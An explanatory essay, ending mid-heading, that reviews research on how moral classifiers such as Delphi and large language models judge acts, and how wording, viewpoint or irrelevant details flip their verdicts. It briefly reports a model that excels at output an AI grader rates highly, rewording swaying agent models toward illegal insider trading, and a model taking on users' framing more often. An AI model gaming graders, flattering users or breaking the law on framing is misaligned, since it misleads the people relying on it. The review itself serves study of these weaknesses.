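ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says nobody knows how robust its abilities are, and expects it to do best where answers can be verified. Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra fits that expectation. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment. He also quotes a test in which the model scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting.

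A model with a wrong idea about a game's rules will soon predict something that doesn't happen, and a proof checker will reject a false step. Moral judgement has no comparable check. If a model wrongly approves of keeping the unwanted promise, someone may object, but the objection is another moral judgement, which could also rest on an irrelevant detail.

Reasoning might let a model check its own verdicts. Suppose it first labels the act "acceptable" because people should keep their promises. It could then generate a reason for that rule, which is that a promise protects the person who receives it. On that principle, it matters that he begged her to break the promise, so there is a reason to revise the verdict. The model could also change a detail that is irrelevant under the principle, such as the colour of his coat, and classify the case again. If the verdict changes, the model has found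 a mistake without outside help. This is an advantage over a classifier that can only compare the sentence with labelled examples.

The check has limits even in arithmetic. Taking a vote among 20 answers helped Shi and colleagues' model, but it could not correct errors that most of the answers shared. Zhao and colleagues' models wrote correct steps and then gave answers that didn't follow from them, so a sound written argument doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it. Today's leading models are far more capable, but consistency still doesn't show that their verdicts are right, because a model that approved of every act would never contradict itself.

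A second model could check each step instead. Yang and colleagues found that a search guided by a learned step-checker made arithmetic reasoning more robust on unfamiliar problems. A step-checker for moral reasoning would need examples of good and bad steps. It would itself be a learned classifier, so it could pick up spurious features from those examples.

Shi and colleagues could confirm by hand that each added sentence left the right answer unchanged. Confirming this for a moral case requires already having a view about which details matter. If a promise had been made to a brother instead of a stranger, some people would expect a different verdict, and others would call the difference a mistake.

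## How well do classifiers trained on moral labels judge?

The best-known classifier trained on moral labels is Delphi, a program that takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and describe how in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi returned "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

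### 1.7 million judgements

The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million labelled examples drawn from five existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Others came from an advice column and short stories. Paid online workers supplied the judgements.

The total overstates how many separate opinions the Norm Bank contains. Its largest source has 292,000 rules of thumb, such as the rule that running a blender at 5am is rude. The team turned these into about 1.45 million examples by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and reversing some judgements.

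Delphi learned two main tasks. In the free-form task, it labels an act good, bad or discretionary (up to the person concerned) and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no task, it agrees or disagrees with a statement such as "women cannot be scientists". The team started from a language model with 11 billion weights that had already received extra training on commonsense questions.

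The idea behind the project comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's shared moral principles from patterns in their judgements of particular cases. Delphi's stated aim is to predict what people would think of an act, whether or not those people are right.

### What the accuracy figure measures

The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi was right on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank. The table compares Delphi with OpenAI's language models of the time.

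| Model | Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | None (trained on the Norm Bank) | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |

The new examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so this is the kind of standard test that a classifier can pass by using shortcuts. The 92.8% averages two scores, 91.2% on the free-form task and 94.3% on the yes/no task. Three workers voted on whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible. This is a lenient test, because people may accept a verdict as plausible even if they would have given a different one themselves.

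When Delphi chose between good, discretionary and bad, it matched the workers' label 80.4% of the time. Counting good and discretionary as a single label raised this to 93.5%, but a program that always chose the more common label would then have scored 66.1%.

GPT-3's 60.2% is an average of classification scores, so it isn't strictly comparable with Delphi's plausibility ratings. But Delphi also did far better than GPT-3 on classification, so its lead is real. More surprisingly, GPT-3 with 30 examples beat GPT-4 with none. GPT-4 was the more capable model, so GPT-3 probably learned from the examples how these workers used the labels. Part of the score therefore measures familiarity with the workers' habits rather than good judgement.

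The team also claims that Delphi generalises to new situations. They tested this on 259 cases, which they made by adding or changing the context of simple acts. Delphi got 88.7% right, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with 30. For instance, both models gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

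Variety in the training data seems to have helped, as it did for Voigt and colleagues' program-writing networks. A smaller model trained on a mixture of simple and complex situations scored 89.7%, while one trained on seven times as many examples, all simple, scored 87.1%. This is good evidence that Delphi could handle new combinations of familiar circumstances, but the cases still concerned everyday life, and the team wrote them itself.

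### Potatoes, presents and bears

The team put Delphi online in October 2021, and people had sent it more than four million queries by the following year. Because many of them were looking for absurd verdicts, the ones they found show that certain failures exist but not how common they are.

A Carnegie Council article by the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan describes two of the best-known cases. In the first, Delphi judged it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. It seems to have relied on a spurious feature, the word "violently". Because violence usually harms someone, the word probably appeared mostly with bad acts in the training data, but it doesn't make mashing potatoes wrong. Delphi no longer gave this verdict by version 1.0.4.

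In the second, Delphi judged how much parents spend on Christmas presents for their own children. It called $15 "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million both "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful". The verdicts are in a sensible order, never becoming more favourable as the sum rises, but they are insensitive to scale, since multiplying $15,000 by a thousand made no difference. Stories about everyday life rarely mention presents worth millions, so these questions were probably very different from the classifier's training data.

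Jiang and colleagues report a clearer inconsistency involving numbers. Delphi approved of practising the drums at noon and at 12:15pm, but called it rude at 12:30pm. A sensible rule about noise must allow it at some hours and not others, but nothing relevant changes between 12:15pm and 12:30pm.

They also found verdict flips, in which the verdict changes when only the presentation of a case does. Delphi judged torturing a cat "in secret" to be "cruel", but torturing it "if others don't see it" to be "okay". It judged that killing a bear or a cute bear was wrong, but misjudged killing an ugly bear. The bear's looks are a morally irrelevant feature, a detail that should not change the verdict under the standard being applied.

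The most alarming example was "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which Delphi also called "okay". The researchers attribute this to harmless phrases that usually accompany good acts. A classifier that only adds up a score for each phrase could produce both good and bad verdicts this way. Suppose it scores "killing a bear" at −2, "to save a child" at +5, "genocide" at −4 and "creates jobs" at +5. It will correctly approve of killing a bear to save a child (+3), but it will also approve of genocide that creates jobs (+1). Delphi is more complicated than this, but a few correct verdicts when context is added don't show that it has learned to weigh considerations against each other.

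In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues tried to correct such errors by combining Delphi with ten explicit moral rules, such as "do not kill". The combined system breaks a description into parts, applies Delphi and the rules to those parts, and looks for the verdict that causes the fewest contradictions. This raised accuracy on hostile queries by 3.7% but lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0%.

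Some odd verdicts aren't clearly errors. Nautilus reports that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad and "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Many people would find it hard to say what the right answers are, or whether they should be the same.

### Changing a few words

Researchers can measure such failures more systematically by choosing harder test cases. An early example is the ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, and its commonsense questions avoid dilemmas that divide people, such as mercy killing. Besides the ordinary test set, it has a hard one made by adversarial filtering, which keeps the examples that other trained models tend to get wrong.

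Jiang and colleagues report scores on both sets for the 11-billion-weight language model underlying Delphi, after training on 100 examples per task. On commonsense morality, it scored 69.9% on the ordinary set and 55.4% on the hard one, where guessing would give about 50%. On justice, where the model had to judge all four slightly different versions of a case correctly, its score fell from 33.9% to 21.1%. Training on the Norm Bank improved results on all five tasks.

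These drops in score are hard to interpret because filtering for examples that models get wrong lowers the scores of similar models almost by design, and may also collect mislabelled examples. Contrast sets avoid this problem. To make one, a person takes a case that the classifier gets right, changes a few words, and decides whether the correct label should change too.

In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) made contrast sets for Moral Stories, one of the datasets in the Norm Bank. Each story contains a social norm, a situation, an intention, an act and its consequences. He tested a classifier that was right on 99.55% of the original stories.

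| Change to the story | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names or genders swapped | Same | 100% |
| Social norm replaced | Same | 98.2% |
| Explicit moral wording added | Same | 77.1% |
| Slanted description | Same | 59.4% |
| Facts changed | Reversed | 51.6% |

The classifier passed the first test perfectly, so names and genders did not sway it. But its judgements often followed moral verdicts stated in the story. Phrases like these, such as one describing Sam as behaving "morally" by shooting the man who took his parking space, reduced accuracy by more than 22 points, even though they did not change the act being judged.

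The 51.6% in the last row means that the classifier detected about half of the changes. It had been right on almost all the original stories, and the changes reversed the correct label. If it had ignored every change, it would have scored close to zero rather than near 50%. It did worst when the object changed, getting only 6 of 23 right. In one such story, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones, so the norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies.

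So the same classifier made unwarranted changes to its verdict and also missed necessary ones. Making it less sensitive to wording in general would reduce the unwarranted changes but could cause it to miss more of the necessary ones.

The contrast sets are small, and Fitzgerald decided the correct labels himself. The row on slanted descriptions is the most doubtful. In one example, he changes a description of throwing away children's clothes to one of throwing away clothes that could have gone to poor children. He acknowledges that the new wording may imply different facts, which could make a different verdict correct. The results for explicit moral wording are better evidence of a fault, because calling a shooting moral adds no fact about it.

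### When the labels are wrong

The errors described so far are all brittleness, meaning that the classifier fails to predict what its own labellers would say about a slightly different case. A classifier can also predict its labellers perfectly and still be wrong, because the labels are answers to a different question from the one its users care about. One can tell these errors apart by showing the case to the original labellers. They would presumably reject Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs, which would make that error brittleness. If they agreed with a mistaken verdict, the fault would lie in the labels.

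Accuracy on held-back examples can't reveal labelling errors, because the test labels contain them too. If labellers are wrong about 10 cases in every 100, a classifier that copies all their mistakes scores 100%, while one that judges every case correctly scores 90%.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, found that some of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral judgements. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice but doesn't mean the person has done anything wrong. It also output "you shouldn't" for a Mormon who drinks coffee, turning a religious rule into a general verdict.

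The labellers were also a narrow group, mostly white and living in the United States. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example of its effect. Delphi called eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. More labels from the same workers would probably have reinforced the error, because a rule against eating with the left hand isn't part of their everyday lives.

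Well-chosen labellers can still produce the wrong labels if researchers ask them the wrong question. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues showed this in 2023 using rules such as a dress code and a ban on aggressive dogs. They asked some people only factual questions about each picture, such as whether the dog looked aggressive, and used the answers to work out whether the picture showed a violation. They showed other people the rule and asked them whether the picture violated it. The factual answers implied more violations, and the two sets of labels differed by about 8% for the dress code and 20% for the dogs.

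Classifiers trained on the factual labels were correspondingly harsher than people who had considered the rule itself. One explanation is that people who know they are judging a violation allow for leniency and context, while people answering a factual question have less reason to. For example, someone may say that a dog looks aggressive in a photograph without thinking it should be banned. The factual labels can therefore all be correct and still be a bad guide to who has broken a rule.

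A similar ambiguity affects one of Delphi's tests. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people "should have" each right, it rejected 0.2% overall. They counted every rejection as bias, but the first wording can be read as a claim about which rights people actually have, and the drop in rejections with "should" suggests that Delphi sometimes treated it that way.

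### Classifiers that enforce rules

Delphi was a research demonstration, but online platforms already use classifiers to decide whether posts break their rules on hate speech. These classifiers respond to irrelevant features and fail on unfamiliar cases.

Maarten Sap, who later worked on Delphi, and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came from the training labels, because workers who didn't recognise the dialect had often taken ordinary expressions as insults. Workers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. A classifier trained on the original labels could therefore score well on a standard test by learning to penalise a dialect.

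In 2021, Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, a set of 29 functional tests designed to find brittleness in hate speech classifiers. Each one checks a specific ability, such as recognising that "not" reverses a hateful statement, or that someone is quoting an insult to condemn it. The classifiers they tested reacted too strongly to particular words and often flagged people objecting to hate speech. A classifier can make such errors and still have high overall accuracy, as happened with waterbirds on land.

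Delphi's training on moral labels helped it somewhat to detect hate speech in unfamiliar forms. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi and the commonsense model they had built it from on the same 100 examples, then compared the two. The examples came from the first round of DynaHate, a dataset whose four rounds get progressively harder.

| Test round | Delphi | Commonsense model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.3 | 86.9 |
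| Second | 71.1 | 67.1 |
| Third | 66.3 | 59.6 |
| Fourth | 65.1 | 59.7 |

These are F1 scores out of 100. Training on moral judgements made no real difference on the familiar round but added four to seven points on the others. Delphi's score still fell by more than 20 points between the first round and the last. With 100 training examples from every round, its score on the last round rose to 77.4, so examples of the harder forms helped more than the moral training had.

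More recent systems don't apply a common standard. In 2025 Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, including dedicated moderation tools and large language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems gave identical sentences very different scores for hate speech, with especially large gaps for sentences about some groups. Stronger models have since replaced several of these systems. The disagreement doesn't show which system was wrong, and some of it may reflect different views of what counts as hate speech. But whether a platform removed a post could depend on which system it had chosen.

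### Describing morality or prescribing it

Talat and colleagues' main objection to Delphi would apply even if its labels were representative and its predictions accurate. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of these workers would call it wrong", so its verdicts prescribe how people should act. They argue that ethics develops through debate and dissent, so an average of people's opinions at one moment can't replace it. They also point out that nobody can hold a program responsible for a bad verdict.

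Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They say they don't make the further argument needed to conclude that everyone should follow the majority. They also oppose using Delphi to make decisions for people.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports how many people gave each answer to a question they were asked. Delphi gives a single verdict, without showing how many people would disagree, and often on a case that no labeller saw. Its brittleness weakens the reply further, because it can lead to verdicts that none of the labellers would accept, and those don't describe anyone's morality.

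The team didn't keep to pure description either, as it acknowledges. It used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to decide which of Delphi's verdicts were biased. It then chose topics that needed correction, had workers correct Delphi's verdicts on 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and retrained Delphi on the corrected labels. The new version rejected 0.7% of the statements about human rights, down from 1.3%. If Delphi had been meant only to predict what its labellers thought, the team would have had no reason to remove a prejudice that Delphi had predicted correctly.

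## Do morally irrelevant details sway language models, and are people steadier?

Unlike Delphi, general-purpose language models are not trained specifically to judge acts, but people increasingly ask them who was in the wrong in a quarrel with a partner or colleague. To test whether irrelevant details sway these models, researchers change one such detail in a case and count how often the verdict changes.

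A count of flipped verdicts is hard to interpret by itself. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may give different verdicts on exactly the same text. The changed detail may also be morally relevant.

### One quarrel in twelve versions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, started with 2,939 posts from early 2025. The posts came from the Reddit forum about quarrels that also supplied some of Delphi's training cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other language models made 129,156 judgements of the altered posts. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or give no verdict.

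There were three kinds of rewrite. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about unusually warm weather. Persuasion cues added a comment such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Changes of viewpoint retold the whole story in the third person or in a first-person style without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

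| Model | Disagreed with itself | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Changes of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The "disagreed with itself" column gives the share of unaltered posts on which three runs of the model did not all give the same verdict. The other columns give the share of verdicts that flipped. On average, surface edits flipped no more verdicts than we would expect from the models' inconsistency alone, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these edits act mostly like noise.

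That comparison makes the models look slightly steadier than they are. A post counts as self-disagreement if even one of three runs gives an odd verdict, whereas a flip is counted only if a single new verdict differs from the most common of the three. If a model gives an odd verdict 2% of the time, about 6% of posts will show disagreement over three runs, but a fourth run will differ from the usual verdict only about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1's 7.3% therefore probably includes a small but real effect of the surface edits.

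Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect, well above the noise. Across all the rewrites, 58% of flips changed the narrator from blamed to cleared or from cleared to blamed. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen.

### Does it matter who tells the story?

A narrator's viewpoint can carry information. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out facts that make them look bad, so a careful listener may be somewhat suspicious of "I only raised my voice once." The same claim in a third-person account looks more like an established fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings may change how deliberate an act seems or how distant the people seem, and that both can be morally relevant.

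This defence works less well for the first-person retellings. The posts were already in the first person, so these retellings mainly removed the forum's language. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole?"). These retellings still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. It's hard to see why removing forum slang should change anyone's view of who was at fault.

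The slang may be a spurious feature. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, which matches the forum's tendency to side with narrators. A model trained on many such posts could have learned to associate the forum's style with that verdict. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The researchers also adapted their question to each format, so some flips may be due to the new question.

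Persuasion cues are even harder to call irrelevant. The sentence "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and a model that ignored it would judge less well. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally said nobody was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three models blamed him. That looks like an overreaction to one sentence, but a person might also find him more controlling once his self-doubt was gone.

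Telling the same quarrel from each side is a stricter test. If a model clears the narrator and blames the other person both times, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used a benchmark that does this and found that a language model sided with both narrators in 45.3% of cases. Training the model on moral arguments that it had scored itself made it resist one irrelevant change but not others. It kept to its verdicts when the order of presentation changed, but it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often than before (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%).

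### Moving the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. In the main study, the model gave its verdict first and then an explanation. In one variant, it explained first. In another, the researchers moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. In a third, the model received only the story, with no instructions.

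On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. The second result is the study's clearest evidence that irrelevant details sway the models, because where an instruction appears has no bearing on who caused a quarrel. The effect ranged from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1.

The researchers conclude that the form of the question matters most, but these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the rewritten stories. The main study kept the forum's own mix of posts, in which most verdicts blamed the other party. The tests of question format used equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. This gave more weight to posts where both sides or neither seemed to be at fault, and those verdicts flip most easily.

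Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three variants. Most of the disagreement came from the variant with no instructions, in which models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgement. They blamed the narrator in 9.2% of these answers, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict first. Another model had to infer a verdict from each free-form answer, which is difficult even for people, as two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. When the researchers explicitly asked for a verdict in three different ways, 64.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts stayed the same across all three.

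Someone who tells a story without asking for a verdict may want comfort, so a gentler answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But it could mislead a user who takes it as an impartial judgement.

### Close cases and second thoughts

Flips were concentrated in ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured ambiguity by asking a model for 15 verdicts on the same post and calculating how widely they were spread:

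$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers with verdict $k$. $H$ is 0 if all the answers have the same verdict and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five possible verdicts. If the verdict is against the narrator in 10 answers and against both sides in 5, $H$ is about 0.40. At that level, a rewrite had an estimated 35% to 55% chance of flipping the verdict, depending on the model. When $H$ was 0.05, the chance was 15% to 25%.

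Any classifier with a decision boundary should behave like this. Suppose a detail changes the difference between two verdicts' scores by 1. If the scores were equal, the probability of one verdict rises from 50% to 73%. If they differed by 5, the same change lowers the favoured verdict's probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%. A very small influence can therefore flip the verdict in a close case, but people may seek advice most often in close cases. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped only 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped at least 30% of the time.

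Longer reasoning helped little in the reasoning models tested, which were o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. Changing the form of the question flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. Three of these models showed their reasoning, which the researchers searched for signs that a model had checked its conclusion or considered an alternative. When such signs appeared under every form of the question, the verdicts agreed across all the forms 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never appeared.

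When one model checked itself on a case, the others did so on the same case 85.2% of the time. This suggests that difficult cases cause both the checking and the disagreement, so the link between the two doesn't show that checking makes verdicts less stable. These are early reasoning models, and the result may not hold for later ones.

### A drunk outside the station

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used details that are more clearly irrelevant. They took the idea from situationism, the view in psychology and philosophy that small features of a situation influence people's conduct more than their character does.

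The team collected 30 short texts and 30 photographs, divided equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. In one pleasant text, you make breakfast on a Saturday morning and read the newspaper. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. The researchers put each text before an unrelated moral question, with the word "Later" between them. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those might excuse someone from a duty.

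They measured the average change in a verdict's probability, regardless of direction. If a text makes one act 20 points more likely to be judged "wrong" and another 20 points less likely, the average is 20 points rather than zero. The largest average, 48 points, came from 500 everyday acts in the Norm Bank, the source of Delphi's training data. The table gives the average probability of the verdict "wrong" for those acts.

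| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

After an unpleasant text, Gemma gave the verdict "wrong" for almost everything. Three of the four models are very small, with three or four billion weights, so their results are weak evidence about the systems most people use. GPT-4.1 is much more capable, but its probability of the verdict "wrong" still changed by 35 percentage points on average after an unpleasant text.

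GPT-4.1 was far steadier when the right choice was obvious, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Its probability of choosing the moral option fell only from 100% to 98.6% after unpleasant texts. Llama's fell from 96.2% to 66.0% after unpleasant texts and to 75.1% after neutral ones, so most of its decline came from having extra text in the prompt, whatever the text's mood.

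Larger models were usually a little steadier, but the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma fell from 99.0% to 87.9% on the obvious choices, while the 4-billion-parameter version fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and turning on reasoning made almost no difference to the one small model tested. Photographs generally had weaker effects than texts.

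The Norm Bank results may partly reflect where the researchers put the texts. They placed them in the system prompt, which often tells a model what role to play, so a model could have treated the story about the drunk as a request to answer like someone who had just met him. One small model's reasoning gives some support for this, since it included the possibility that an earlier bad experience had put the user in a bad mood. The smell at the station is relevant to predicting what an irritated person would say, but the researchers asked whether the act was wrong, and the smell is irrelevant to that.

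Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They wrote 1,000 moral cases with the help of language models, then added Shaw and colleagues' texts, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same.

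The two sets of results are compatible because Kilov and colleagues didn't measure verdicts. A model may list the same considerations after reading about the drunk but give them different weight. The study also compared the lists by their embeddings, which might miss a small difference that matters, such as whether a promise was still wanted. Still, its result suggests that the models could usually recognise what mattered in a case despite irrelevant material.

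### Details that ought to count

To be useful as a judge, a model must respond to some changes in a story. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied details that many people consider relevant. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variation adds that killing him could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your own family.

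Across 22 models and 302 dilemmas, these variations nearly always made a model more likely to break the moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strictly followed the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. On average, mentioning good consequences had the largest effect.

Calling these shifts errors requires a moral theory. A strict utilitarian would object if a model's answer changed because the hostages were your family, while many other people would object if it didn't. The variation about consequences may also change the facts, since preventing further crimes is a benefit the original dilemma didn't mention.

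Sauter and Schirmer also adjusted this sensitivity in a small Llama model. They recorded the numbers in one of its layers for pairs of original and altered dilemmas, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to pairs where the alteration had changed the model's choice more. Subtracting that average while the model answered new dilemmas removed the shift in its choices, and adding it made the shift larger. The adjustment lowered scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. A developer could therefore make a model more or less partial to family, but would first have to decide how partial it should be.

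### Rewording and reordering

Changes in wording and order are easier to call irrelevant. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine leading models as agents that had to act on a dilemma instead of commenting on it. In one scenario, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak. It has orders to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts and numbers.

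At one level of harm, rewording alone took a model from almost never choosing a particular action to almost always choosing it, a change of 99 percentage points. This was the largest effect among many combinations of model, scenario and level of harm, so it isn't typical. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible. But in a separate scenario about insider trading, which is plainly illegal, rewording changed the likelihood that a model would break the law by up to 88.7 percentage points.

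Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. A ranking must be transitive, which means that if $x$ is worse than $y$ and $y$ is worse than $z$, then $x$ must be worse than $z$. A model's answers would fit no ranking if, for example, it said that injuring bystanders is worse than betraying an ally, that betraying an ally is worse than destroying a temple, and that destroying a temple is worse than injuring bystanders.

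The researchers used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked five models to choose the worse wrong in each of the 21 possible pairs. Each model did this at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 complete sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers.

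In 36 of the 60 sets, the options to which the model gave the higher probability fitted a single ranking, which is far more than chance would produce. The 21 choices can form 2,097,152 patterns, of which only 5,040 fit a ranking, so random choices would fit one about 0.24% of the time. But the models seldom favoured one option strongly in every choice. Only 8 sets still fitted a ranking when every choice needed a probability of at least 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

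Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad. But this doesn't mean that order determined most of the choices, because a single changed choice among 21 can change a ranking. If each choice independently had a 9% chance of changing, about 86% of the sets would change. GPT-5.2 was again the steadiest, with no change in three of its six comparisons.

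Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. A benchmark that reports only averages can therefore make a model seem to have settled values that it doesn't apply in individual cases.

The researchers queried these models between January and April 2026, with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2's results suggest that newer models may be steadier, but GPT-5.2 is only one model, and several more capable ones have come out since. The results therefore give no reliable estimate of how often the leading models of late 2026 change their verdicts for irrelevant reasons.

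### How steady are people?

People also respond to wording and order. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would certainly save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. Only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, at least half of the participants would probably have chosen differently if they had read the other description.

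Expertise does little to protect people's moral judgements from irrelevant details. In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders. One set concerned the trolley problem, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. People judge diverting the trolley onto one person more harshly if they have first considered pushing someone in front of it. The order affected philosophers about as much as the others, and it also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

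In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to pause and think about other ways to describe the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion, were no steadier.

Order effects are partly defensible. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may notice a similar feature in the next case and want to be consistent. But this defence is weak for experts who already knew both cases, and it doesn't apply to Wasson and colleagues' models, because they received both options together before choosing.

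The evidence on smells and noise is much weaker. Shaw and colleagues cite two well-known experiments. In 1975, Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon had a man with his arm in a cast drop books in the street. About 80% of passers-by helped under normal conditions, but only 15% did when a lawnmower was running nearby. In 1997, Robert Baron reported that shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells such as baking. Both experiments measured whether people helped a stranger, not whether they thought an act was wrong, and someone who hurries away from a lawnmower may still believe helping would have been right.

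Experiments on disgust come closer to moral judgement, but their results have mostly not held up. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available studies in 2015 and found that unrelated disgust made moral judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. The effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In an earlier experiment with 57 participants, a bitter drink had apparently made people judge more harshly. A team from several universities repeated it in 2020 with 1,137 participants and did not find the effect.

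Critics of situationism question experiments like these, or argue that a good character can include sensitivity to circumstances. Others accept the results but conclude only that real virtue is rare. Whichever view is right, it would be a mistake to excuse a language model's reaction to a mention of a bad smell on the grounds that people react the same way, because there is strong evidence that order and wording change people's moral verdicts but only poor evidence that smells do.

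### The same cases for people and models

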